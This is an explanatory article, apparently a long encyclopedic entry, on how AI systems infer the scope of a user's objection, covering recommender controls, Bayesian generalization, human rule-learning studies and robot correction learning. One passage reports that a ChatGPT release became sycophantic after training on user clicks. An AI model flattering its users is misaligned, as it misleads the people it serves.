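# Inferring Human Preferences at the Wrong Level of Generality

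## What is a preference learned at the wrong level of generality?

A preference learned at the wrong level of generality is a real preference that an AI system applies to the wrong set of cases. Suppose an assistant drafts an email to a user's boss and ends it with a smiling emoji. The user deletes the emoji and sends the email. The deletion is good evidence that the user did not want an emoji there, but it does not show which other messages the user would want without one. Perhaps this email carried bad news and a smile would be fine next time. Perhaps the user wants no emojis in any email to the boss, in any work message, or in anything the assistant writes. The next draft will either contain an emoji or not, so the assistant acts on one of these readings even if no designer thought about the choice.

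An objection here is any sign that a person rejects an output or action, such as a correction, a dislike, a lower ranking, an edit, or a complaint. Its scope is the set of cases it applies to. The level of generality is how wide a scope the system infers, from a single case to a whole category. Overgeneralization means applying a preference to cases the person did not mean it to cover, and undergeneralization means failing to apply it to cases they did mean it to cover. So removing emojis everywhere is not an error if the user dislikes them everywhere. But people do not always have a scope in mind when they object, and sometimes the only test of the inferred scope is how they react to the next few cases.

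Suppose the user meant "no emojis" to apply only to emails to the boss. Tomorrow's email asking the boss for a day off is an in-scope case. A chat message to a teammate about the same project is a near-scope case, similar to the first but not covered by the preference. A request to explain how vaccines work is unrelated, so it is out of scope. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, drew this three-way division while studying spoken-style instructions to language models, with a similar emoji example. The near-scope cases are the hard ones, because an assistant that had wrongly concluded "no emojis in messages" would handle both the email and the vaccine question correctly, and its mistake would show only in the chat message to the teammate.

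### The dimensions of scope

The scope of a preference varies along at least five dimensions: the object, the situation, time, the person and the reason. A system can infer a scope that is too wide on one dimension and too narrow on another. For instance, it might remove emojis from every message the user sends today, then put them all back next week.

The object is what the person objects to. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* describes separate controls for rejecting one video, for rejecting its channel, and for seeing fewer Shorts, the site's short-video format. The same irritation could lead a viewer to use any of the three. With other controls, it is unclear how much a rejection covers. In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), a Facebook user describes dismissing a recommendation as irrelevant and reading that no more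 recommendations "like this" would follow, but the user could not know what kind of similarity was meant.

In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They sorted the users' feedback by whether its "minimum scope" was part of an item, a whole item, or a class of items. They placed the "Not interested" button at the level of the single item, but the people who pressed it also wanted to stop similar content. How similar is hard to judge, since one participant's comments showed that someone can enjoy fashion posts in general and still not want many of them.

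The situation is the set of circumstances in which the preference should guide the system. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines it by recipient and task. For example, a user may like jokes and emojis in everyday chat but not want them in a letter asking a court clerk for a filing extension. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) defines it more broadly, including companions, the occasion, available resources and the user's physical or emotional state. In one of its cases, a person who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market counter with only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. The person still has the preference but can't follow it for this order, so an assistant that deleted it from memory would make a new mistake at the next café. Sometimes the user has to mark the situation by hand. YouTube suggests turning off viewing history while researching a school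 project on a subject of no personal interest, then turning it back on afterward.

Preferences can also be temporary. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a feature that lets users of Threads, Meta's social network, ask in a post for more or less of a topic. The feed then adjusts for three days. That suits someone avoiding talk of a television series they haven't caught up on, but it would poorly serve someone with a lasting aversion. Li and colleagues found the opposite failure in their interviews. One participant had often searched for the anime series *Haikyuu!!*, then moved on to another, but kept getting *Haikyuu!!* posts even after searching for the new one.

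A fourth dimension is which users the objection should apply to. The user who deletes the emoji may mean it for their own drafts, but some systems pool such signals across users. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by the news site 9to5Mac, OpenAI said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT replies feed into the training of the model that everyone uses. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) linked those clicks to a release that flattered its users. One participant interviewed by Li and colleagues avoided "Not interested" because she thought that enough such clicks might keep a post from others who needed it, so she swiped past instead. On Threads, Meta lets users explicitly share preferences by reposting someone else's request, which applies it to their own feed.

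The last dimension, the reason, often determines the other four. If the user removed the emoji because the email was formal, the preference probably also covers jokes and strings of exclamation marks. If the user removed it because it displayed badly on the boss's phone, a different emoji would do. YouTube asks for a reason when a viewer rejects a video, and two of the possible answers are "I've already watched the video" and "I don't like the video". The first is almost no evidence against recommending similar videos. Language models have trouble applying a reason to new cases. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested them on situations that shared the underlying reason for a stated preference but not its surface features, and reports lower scores there than on the original preference when the models weren't reminded to consult it.

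### Four kinds of system

Four families of technology turn objections into future behaviour, and they differ in what they take in and what they produce.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person values from their actions. Its input is demonstrations, such as someone guiding a robot arm through a task, or corrections, such as someone pushing the arm onto another path. Its output is a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, and the robot picks the behaviour with the best score. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances.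 The robot cannot tell from this whether the distance was unimportant or the person was merely busy with the cup.

A reward model learns from judgements instead of actions. It is trained on requests, each with two candidate answers and a mark for the better one. It can then give a numerical score to any answer to any request, including the great majority that nobody has judged, and developers use those scores to train a second model to give high-scoring answers. The user's edit could enter such a dataset as a pair of drafts, with the one without the emoji ranked higher, but the pair would not include the reason for the ranking.

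Recommender systems observe what people do on a platform, such as what they click, like, dislike and subscribe to, and how long they linger on a post. They use this to build a profile of each user, often by comparing users or items with one another, and then select what to show next. A user's objection is weighed alongside many other signals, most of which the user never intended as messages to the system. Users also send some messages deliberately without pressing a button. In the study by Li and colleagues, 20 participants deliberately skipped posts to see fewer of that kind, nearly as many as the 21 who used "Not interested".

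An assistant with persistent memory carries stored facts and preferences about a user from one conversation to the next, and bases its replies on both the memory and the current conversation. Yoon and colleagues describe placing the stored text at the start of each new dialogue as a widespread method. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists possible sources of memory that include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Some settings limit where memory is used or created. For example, a project's context can be limited to that project, and a temporary chat creates no memories. These settings apply to a whole group of conversations, so they cannot specify that one preference applies only with the user's boss and another applies with everyone.

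The wording of a note in an assistant's memory affects how broadly the assistant applies a preference. "Removed an emoji from an email to the boss" and "dislikes emojis" could both record the same deletion, but they would lead the assistant to act differently for months. Some designs encourage the broader wording. *Mem-PAL* (2025) instructs a language model to condense a user's past experiences into a one-sentence principle, which must be abstract even if it is based on a single experience. The instructions also tie each principle to a type of request, which somewhat limits how broadly it applies.

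### What each error costs, and who notices

A user can usually see undergeneralization. For example, the emoji reappears in the next email to the boss, and the user deletes it again. Two participants interviewed by Li and colleagues found they had to press "Not interested" several times before a platform showed them less similar content. One noticed that closely related posts stopped but somewhat related ones kept coming, and she started using the button less.

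Even an error that is plain to the user may leave few traces in the system's data, because people tire of objecting. Among the 7,601 viewers of recommended videos described in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), about 60 percent had reported fewer than one in a thousand of the videos they saw, and over 95 percent had reported fewer than one in a hundred. Many probably just skipped what they disliked. Because objections are so rare, developers have a reason to apply each one as broadly as possible, which is how the other error arises.

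A system that overgeneralizes an objection mostly errs by leaving things out. If a user dislikes one cooking video and the system removes them all, the feed is still full and doesn't show what is missing, so the user has nothing to object to. The system also gets no clicks on the missing videos, which might have shown that it was wrong.

Psychologists and economists call this pattern the hot stove effect, a name Jerker Denrell and James March gave it in 2001. A learner who avoids whatever went badly will not find out if the bad experience was misleading, but one who wrongly likes something keeps trying it and soon corrects the mistake. The bias arises even if the learner only cuts back on an option instead of avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average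 so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Over many such learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7 percent of them end up believing that the option's average payoff is negative. This happens because a positive first impression is averaged with ten later trials and a negative one with only one. The bias fades if sampling goes on long enough, so a recommender that shows less of a topic may eventually correct its estimate, but one that has dropped the topic cannot.

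Denrell's learners go wrong through bad luck with noisy payoffs, but learners can also mistake the scope of what they learn without any bad luck. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) showed this with a task whose structure closely matches the emoji case. Its 101 participants played beekeepers choosing whether to harvest honey from hives. The cartoon bees varied in four features, such as the number of legs or the pattern on the body. Bees were dangerous only when they combined two particular feature values, just as the emoji may be unwelcome only in combination with the boss. Harvesting from a friendly hive paid two cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost ten. As part of the design, some participants learned what they had missed whenever they avoided a hive, while the others learned nothing about the hives they avoided.

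Later, in a test without feedback, the participants who had always learned the outcome chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time, against 71.5 percent for the rest. A rule based on one feature matched 83 percent of the second group's choices, against 74 percent of the first group's, so the second group was avoiding a whole class of harmless bees rather than just guessing more. They also estimated, on average, that 35.8 percent of hives were dangerous, while the first group estimated 28.2 percent. The true share was 25 percent, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. In the researchers' computer simulations, the trap disappeared when the learner received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen cases, so the trap came from the learner avoiding the cases that would have corrected it, not from the amount of feedback.

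The experiment concerns people and a small learning model. A commercial recommender is much larger and learns from many users, but its earlier choices also affect the data it learns from. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) points out that live recommenders regularly retrain on behaviour that their earlier recommendations influenced. Those data contain little about items the system did not recommend.

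The contrast in visibility holds for objections but weakens or reverses for likings, because a liking applied too widely can be easy to notice. One participant told Li and colleagues that after he watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, his feed filled with AI content. He noticed at once and stopped using the app for a while. If an assistant remembered that a user likes jokes and put one in the letter to the court clerk, the mistake would be just as obvious, at least to the clerk. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) ranks misapplying a preference as worse than missing one, because a missed preference makes a reply less helpful, while a misapplied one can show unwanted or sensitive material to people the user never meant to see it. That ranking seems right for messages to third parties. It is less clear for a private feed, where reading an objection too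 widely harms a user who may never learn of it.

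## Why does one objection not reveal its own scope?

An objection concerns one case, but that case belongs to many possible sets of cases. Suppose everything the user might write with the assistant falls into 200 situations, one of which is the email with the deleted emoji. If any set of situations could be the scope of the preference, then 2^199 scopes, or about 8 × 10^59, include that email. Half of these also include an email asking the boss for a day off, and the same number include an explanation of how vaccines work. The deletion alone therefore gives the assistant no more reason to leave emojis out of the day-off email than out of the vaccine explanation.

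Further objections do not show whether a preference covers a new situation. After objections in fifty situations, half of the remaining scopes include any given fifty-first situation and half exclude it. A system can generalize only if it starts with some assumption about which scopes people are likely to mean. Its hypothesis space is the set of possible preferences it can represent and choose among, and even a small one usually contains several scopes that fit the same objection.

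### Keeping every rule that fits

One way to handle the surplus of rules is to keep them all. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes an algorithm that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, and discusses its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The surviving rules form the version space. There may be very many, but a proposition in the textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* shows that a program need only store the most specific and the most general of them. Every rule between these also survives.

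When a user deletes an emoji from an email to their boss, "no emojis" could apply to emails to the boss, all work messages, or everything the assistant writes. If the user then deletes an emoji from a chat with a teammate, the first scope is too narrow, and work messages becomes the narrowest scope that fits. If the user instead praises the emoji in a birthday greeting to a friend, the last scope is too broad, and work messages becomes the broadest scope that fits. With both examples, only work messages remains. Real scopes often overlap without one containing the other, as "formal messages" and "work messages" do, so there can be several narrowest or broadest scopes that fit.

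No number of further objections about the boss would move either edge. The method can't recover from mistakes. If the user accidentally deletes an emoji from a message to a friend, Mitchell's algorithm permanently eliminates the work-messages rule. It also can't settle the cases between the edges. After the first deletion, two of the three rules forbid an emoji in the chat with the teammate and one allows it, but the version space doesn't rank the rules by likelihood.

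### Weighing the rules by size

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* uses Bayes' theorem to give each surviving rule a probability. Here, each rule is a possible scope, h. Its prior, p(h), is its plausibility before any objection. The likelihood, p(X | h), is the probability of observing the objections X if h were the true scope. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results for all scopes sum to 1, gives the posterior, p(h | X). To judge a new case, the learner adds the posteriors of all the scopes that include it. This is called hypothesis averaging, and it means the learner doesn't have to commit to one scope.

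The likelihood depends on how the examples were chosen. Tenenbaum assumed that each is drawn at random from the true set. If that set has |h| members, the probability of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|, and the probability of n independent draws is 1/|h|^n. A set that leaves out any of the examples has a likelihood of zero. The resulting preference for small sets is called the size principle. A user who dislikes emojis everywhere could have objected in any of 200 situations, so an objection about an email to the boss would be something of a coincidence, whereas it would be expected from a user who dislikes them only in those emails.

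Suppose that emails to the boss make up 10 situations, work messages 50 (including those 10), and everything 200. Let the priors be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, perhaps because past users mostly had work messages in mind. After one objection, the three products are 0.2/10 = 0.02, 0.5/50 = 0.01 and 0.3/200 = 0.0015. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give probabilities of about 63 percent for emails to the boss, 32 percent for work messages and 5 percent for everything. The narrowest scope is now the most probable, although it had the lowest prior. After three objections, all to emails to the boss, its probability is about 98 percent.

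These figures depend on examples being drawn at random from within the scope, which researchers call strong sampling. If the user has so far used the assistant only for emails to the boss, any objection would have concerned one of those emails, whatever its scope. All three scopes then have the same likelihood, and the posterior equals the prior. In this case, called weak sampling, an example can eliminate a scope but cannot favour one surviving scope over another, as in a version space.

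| Scope | Situations | Prior | One objection, strong sampling | Three objections, strong sampling | One or three objections, weak sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to the boss | 10 | 20% | 63% | 98% | 20% |
| Work messages | 50 | 50% | 32% | 2% | 50% |
| Everything | 200 | 30% | 5% | 0.02% | 30% |

The difference between strong and weak sampling matters most for near-scope cases. For the chat with the teammate, hypothesis averaging adds the posteriors of the two broader scopes. After one objection, the probability that the preference covers the chat is about 37 percent under strong sampling and 80 percent under weak sampling. After three, it falls to 2 percent under strong sampling but stays at 80 percent under weak sampling. The same deletions could therefore lead one assistant to keep emojis in the chat and another to remove them, because they assume different kinds of sampling.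 What an assistant should do at 37 percent also depends on how harmful each error would be and how much trouble it would be to ask. The calculation covers only the three listed scopes, so their probabilities would add up to 100 percent even if the real problem was how the emoji displayed on the boss's phone.

### Between the two assumptions

Real objections rarely fit either assumption exactly. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee give the example of someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all Australian and all about 4.5 percent alcohol. Someone who assumes strong sampling would be fairly sure that all beer is about that strong, and would be surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5 percent. But the second Victoria Bitter adds nothing to the first, and bars that serve one of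 these brands often serve the others. Similarly, three emojis deleted from one email thread with the boss are closer to one objection than to three.

Navarro and colleagues treat strong and weak sampling as the two ends of a scale. With probability θ, an example is drawn from the true set, and with probability 1 − θ, it is drawn from all possible cases and happens to fall inside that set. The likelihood of one example is then (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|, where |X| is the number of all possible cases. A θ of 1 is strong sampling and a θ of 0 is weak sampling.

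In the emoji example, even a small θ has a large effect. If θ is 0.1, the probability that the user's objection applies only to emails to the boss is 38 percent after one objection and 78 percent after three. So an assistant that was nearly sure that objections only reflect where people use it would still become fairly confident of the narrow scope after three of them. If the user had written only to the boss that week, this confidence would be unfounded, and the assistant would keep putting emojis in other work messages where the user didn't want them.

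### What silence is worth

An assistant can record where the user saw an emoji and left it alone, which may be a better guide than a guess about sampling. Suppose the assistant puts an emoji in the chat with the teammate and the user sends the message unchanged. We would expect this if the preference covers only emails to the boss, but if it covers all work messages, the user must have disliked the emoji and sent it anyway.

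How much the silence counts therefore depends on q, the probability that the user would have objected to an unwanted emoji there. The assistant multiplies the weight of every scope that includes the chat by 1 − q. Starting from the priors above, and with weak sampling, a q of 0.9 raises the narrow scope from 20 to 71 percent, while a q of 0.1 raises it only to 22 percent. When q is 0.1, it takes 22 tolerated emojis to provide as much evidence as one does when q is 0.9. Even that number is optimistic, because it assumes the user decides afresh each time whether to object. A user who has given up correcting the assistant will be silent every time, so further silences add no evidence.

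Viewers rarely report the videos recommended to them, so q, the chance that someone objects to an output they dislike, is probably low on many platforms. The reporting rate is not the same as q because it also counts videos that viewers liked, but it is low enough that an unreported video is poor evidence that the viewer was content. Users are more likely to edit a draft they dislike, because it goes out under their name.

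The size principle is in a way a substitute for a record of the cases that drew no objection. A learner that has only a list of objections has no data on those cases. If it assumes that the user met emojis equally often in all 200 situations, the absence of objections outside emails to the boss becomes informative, and the 1/|h| in the formula captures this. A system with a full record of what the user saw doesn't need the assumption, though it still needs an estimate of q.

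### How people generalize from a few examples

Tenenbaum tested the Bayesian account on eight people with a number game. A hidden program accepted some of the numbers up to 100, and the players saw one or more accepted numbers, chosen at random. They then rated how likely the program was to accept others. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near certain and nearly everything else near zero. "Even numbers" also fits those four examples, but there are 50 even numbers and only a handful of powers of two, so the size principle favours the smaller set by a factor of thousands.

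The full model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74 percent, and a version that always chose the smallest set that fit the examples accounted for 47 percent. The second version did well after a single example and failed only when there were several. Since one example hardly separates it from the full model, it is hard to infer the scope of a first objection from how people generalize.

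The game also encouraged players to assume strong sampling, because they knew that the examples were random draws from the concept. In two experiments where people had to guess where the examples came from, Navarro and colleagues found that most generalized as if they assumed a mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the mixture differed widely from person to person and shifted with the pattern of the data. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit, though not consistently even then.

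Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, looked for the principle in judgements of similarity. If people treat a shared feature as a possible category, sharing a rare feature should make two things seem more alike than sharing a common one. In 36 of 37 sets of words and pictures, the more common a feature was, the less it counted in people's judgements. The strength of the effect varied widely, even between nearly identical sets of fruit, and they could not find the cause. They also cite an earlier derivation of the same pattern that does not require random sampling, so the pattern does not show that people assume strong sampling.

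A newer analysis gives the size principle even less support in the number game, a standard task for testing it. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared a Bayesian model with people's answers to 255 sets of examples. With the model's settings fixed in advance, its mismatch with those answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.36 with the size principle and 0.33 without it. Removing the priors instead raised the mismatch to 0.66. People's generalizations in this game thus seem to depend heavily on which rules they find plausible beforehand, and much less on how many numbers each rule covers.

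### How people infer the scope of a rule

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and several collaborators have studied how people work out the scope of a rule from seeing others break it, which is closer to the case of objections than number concepts are. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then labelled each of four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, "This is against the rule." The participants had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

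The researchers varied the size of the group the four offenders came from. When that group made up 20 percent of the island's population, participants extended the rule to the other group 28 percent of the time. This rose to 39 percent when the offenders' group made up half the population, and to 48 percent when it made up 80 percent. The direction fits the size principle, because if the rule covered everyone, four offenders would be less likely to all come from a small group. Among 120 children given the 20 and 80 percent versions, those aged seven and eight also adjusted to group size, while those aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone.

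The adults still inferred broad rules far more often than the principle predicts. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, an earlier report of the adult experiment, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) modelled a learner with strong sampling and no initial preference between broad and narrow rules. Their formula gives the broad rule a probability of 0.2 percent in the first condition, 6 percent in the second and 29 percent in the third. They suggest that people start out expecting rules to be broad.

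But one fixed expectation cannot produce all three results. To match them, the learner would have to favour the broad rule beforehand by about 240 to 1 in the first condition, 10 to 1 in the second and only 2 to 1 in the third. The mixture from Navarro and colleagues comes closer. With no initial preference and a θ of 0.06, it predicts 30, 44 and 49 percent. So the participants may have been influenced less by a preference for broad rules than by doubt that the video's four offenders were a fair sample. Averages over hundreds of people cannot settle this, because a group with many different expectations could produce the same figures.

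Rules can also differ in whether they cover only what someone does or also what they let happen. A user who deletes an emoji might want the assistant to stop adding emojis, or to make sure that none remain, including one that a colleague typed into a shared draft. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments by Nichols and others in which participants learned a rule from examples of people causing an outcome. Participants applied the rule to other people who caused other outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent one. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, explains such narrow readings by the size principle, since cases of causing an outcome are a subset of cases of causing or allowing it.

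However, the size principle gets most of its strength from repeated examples, and participants reached the narrow reading after a single violation. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, therefore propose that people's prior comes from experience. Most rules people learn prohibit doing something but don't prohibit allowing it to happen, so people expect the next rule to be the same. If they are right, an assistant could similarly use the preferences whose scope it has already settled to estimate how broad a new one is likely to be.

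### How language models generalize from a few examples

Bazigaran and Sohn gave the same number game to o1-mini, an OpenAI model released in 2024. After one example, people spread their guesses over nearby numbers and over rules such as "multiples of five", while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With more examples, its answers moved toward those of the Bayesian model, and with four they fitted it about as well as people's did. The best match for o1-mini was a version of the Bayesian model that uses the likelihood without priors, which for a single number favours the narrowest concept. An assistant that treated objections this way would take the emoji out of the one email and learn nothing for the next. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B generalized even less systematically. All four models are old, so the results are a poor guide to what current assistants do.

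A language model can also supply the candidate rules, and Bayes' rule can then weigh them. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes a system in which a model reads the examples and proposes up to 100 rules in plain English. The system translates each rule into a short program to find which numbers it covers, then weighs the rules by their prior probability and by how many numbers they cover. The likelihood includes a small chance that an example is a stray, so one accidental deletion would only make a scope less probable, whereas Mitchell's algorithm would eliminate it.

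With a prior fitted to human ratings, the system closely predicted held-out ratings. GPT-4, asked directly whether a number belonged, gave answers quite unlike people's. Ellis points out that this does not make GPT-4 wrong, since there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60. An objection often does have a correct interpretation, which is what the user meant. That makes the fitted prior the more useful part of the result here, since it shows that a system can learn from data which rules people tend to have in mind.

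### Corrections that leave out the condition

Spoken corrections contain more information than a deletion, but they often leave the scope just as unclear. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) uses the example of a robot that must wipe almonds off a table gently and marker ink firmly. The paper tests a simplified version in which a simulated learner acts on coloured shapes, choosing a speed, an energy and a direction, while a teacher corrects its mistakes. If the learner acts slowly on a red square and the teacher replies, "no, do it quickly," the learner can't tell from the correction alone whether the rule covers red squares, all red things or all squares.

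The learner keeps a running count for and against each rule. The correction about a red square adds one to the count in favour of all three rules (for red things, squares and red squares), or less if the learner is unsure that the object is red. Later cases separate the rules. If the learner acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", that counts against the rule for all red things. A "yes" to a slow action on a blue square counts against the rule for all squares, which leaves the rule for red squares. The counts don't include a size principle, which would favour the narrowest rule that fits the corrections, so ten more corrections about red squares would support all three rules equally.

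In each experiment the learner faced 100 situations, five times over, and Appelgren and Lascarides counted how often the teacher had to correct it. When the teacher always stated the full rule, the learner needed 5 corrections on average, against 16 for one that acted at random. When the teacher left the condition out of half the rules, the averages were 11 and 31. The second set of rules was evidently harder, since the random learner also did worse on it. In both experiments the learner made about a third as many mistakes as the random one, so the missing conditions seem to have made little difference.

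Learning from "yes" also helped. Without it, the averages rose from 5 to 7 and from 11 to 13. But this teacher objected to every mistake and approved every success (q = 1), and few users are so diligent. The teacher also named every relevant colour in at least one full correction. The learner started with no concept of red, so it could not have represented the right rule if the teacher had never used the word.

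## How does inverse reinforcement learning work out what a correction was about?

Someone who pushes a robot arm off its planned path shows where the arm should go but not why. The arm may have been too high, too close to a laptop or too close to the person. Inverse reinforcement learning has to choose among such explanations before it can change the robot's later behavior. Robotics researchers developed most of the methods below between 2017 and 2023, often using an arm carrying a cup, but the same difficulties arise when an assistant learns from a user deleting an emoji.

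### From a push to a change in weights

The standard method describes a path by a few features, which are measurable properties such as the cup's height above the table or its tilt. Adding up each feature over all the points of a path ξ gives a list of totals, Φ(ξ). The path's cost, θ·Φ(ξ), is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by a weight. The robot has the features but must estimate the person's weights, θ, so it plans the path with the lowest cost under its current estimate.

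The method also assumes the person is noisily rational, meaning that they usually push in a way that lowers the cost without much effort, but sometimes get it wrong. The probability of a push u is proportional to exp(−β(θ·Φ(ξ_H) + λ|u|²)). Here ξ_H is the path after the push, |u|² is the effort, and λ is how much the person minds effort. A large β describes someone who nearly always finds the best push, and a β of 0 describes someone who pushes at random.

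From these assumptions, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, derived a short rule for updating the weights. The robot first bends its planned path, ξ_R, smoothly in the direction of the push to get ξ_H. It then computes

new θ = old θ − α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)),

where α sets the size of the step. (They write the rule with a plus sign, because they score paths by reward instead of cost.) Suppose α is 0.1 and the push lowers the total for height by 4. The weight on height then rises by 0.4, so height becomes more costly and the robot carries the cup lower for the rest of the task.

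The new weight applies wherever the robot can measure the feature, so the designer's choice of features largely determines how widely the correction applies. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes the arm closer to one table, and the robot then also moves closer to a second table. They present this as an advantage, and it is one if the person cares about tables in general.

The usual alternative is to interpret the push as narrowly as possible. Many robot arms yield while someone pushes and then return to their original path. Losey and colleagues had ten people correct a real arm that either did this or updated its weights. People spent less time and force correcting the arm when it learned. They rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 when it didn't learn, but they did not find it more predictable. Each task had only one weight for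 the robot to learn, so the experiment shows that generalizing from a push saves work when the feature being corrected is specified in advance.

### One push, several features

It is hard to push a seven-joint arm straight down without also tilting the cup. Suppose the push in the example above also raises the total for tilt by 1. The same update then lowers the weight on tilt by 0.1, and the robot becomes less careful about keeping the coffee upright. The person never objected to that care, but now has to teach it to the robot again.

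In 2018, Bajcsy, Losey and their colleagues proposed a remedy in which the robot assumes that each push is about one feature. The robot puts all the features on a common scale, finds the one that changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, the weight on height rises and the weight on tilt stays the same. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to accidentally pull it toward their own body. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the robot behaved identically under both methods.

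The results with 12 real people were mixed. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the robot closer to the right weights than updating them all at once. When only the height was wrong, it kept the angle's weight more accurate but learned the height's weight less accurately. This may be because some pushes meant to correct the height tilted the cup even more, so the rule updated the angle's weight instead of the height's. In both tasks, the rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants said they had less to undo. It did not significantly reduce the time they spent or the force they used.

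The update also treats each push as separate evidence, although people sometimes push a second time only to fix a side effect of the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore presents a method that learns from a series of corrections together.

### A condition needs its own feature

Choosing between height and tilt identifies what the person objected to but not when the objection applies, which the same arithmetic can get wrong. Suppose an assistant has one feature that counts the emojis in a message and another that records whether the message goes to the boss. The user deletes an emoji from an email to the boss. This changes the number of emojis but not the recipient, so the whole update goes to the weight on emojis, and the assistant now avoids them with everyone. No pair of weights could limit the objection to the boss, because a weighted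 sum can only add the two features' separate contributions.

The designer can fix this by adding features for the combinations. Suppose the assistant counts emojis in all messages, emojis in work messages, and emojis in emails to the boss. The deletion lowers all three counts by 1, so each weight rises by α. The penalty for an emoji is now 3α in an email to the boss, 2α in a chat with a teammate, and α in a birthday greeting to a friend. The correction therefore affects every message, though it has less effect on those less like the original. Updating one weight at a time doesn't help, because all three features changed by the same amount.

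If the user then adds an emoji back to the teammate chat, the weights on all messages and on work messages return to zero, and only the penalty for emoji in emails to the boss remains. So the method can find the right scope, but only if the user notices the missing emoji and puts it back.

Recent evidence suggests that weighted sums also describe people's physical corrections poorly. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They inferred the task's goal from the corrections and measured how far the inferred probabilities were from the right answer. With one way of interpreting the corrections, the mismatch was 1.57 for a weighted sum and 0.07 for a small neural network that used the same features, where 0 is a perfect match. A network can represent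 combinations of features that nobody specified in advance, but many more preferences then fit any one correction.

They mainly asked whether the timing of a person's intervention is informative too. They assumed that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse in the person's eyes until the person intervened, so that each moment before the intervention was better than the next. Using comparisons between these moments, they predicted the time left until an intervention with an average error of about 0.94 seconds, against 1.18 seconds using comparisons between the corrected path and the planned one. The comparisons with the planned path were especially good for inferring the goal. A model that combined both kinds of comparison did well on both tasks and worked about as well for people whose corrections it had not seen, but it was not significantly better than the best single source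 on either task. The experiment tested only prediction, so it is not known whether a robot that used the timing would need fewer corrections.

### When the right feature is missing

All of these updates assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) examined what happens when it doesn't in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm away from their body because it is too close. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it does have one for its distance from the table. The push happens to bring the arm slightly nearer to the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table. Tracking its uncertainty would not help, because every explanation it could consider would be wrong.

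The remedy relies on people's tendency not to waste effort. If the person had wanted the arm lower, they would have pushed it down. They pushed mostly sideways, so they probably wanted something else.

The robot works this out in several steps. It records the actual push, u, and calculates the feature totals of the path that results. It then searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same totals. The difference in effort gives an estimate of how relevant the push was to the features the robot has:

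β̂ = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²)).

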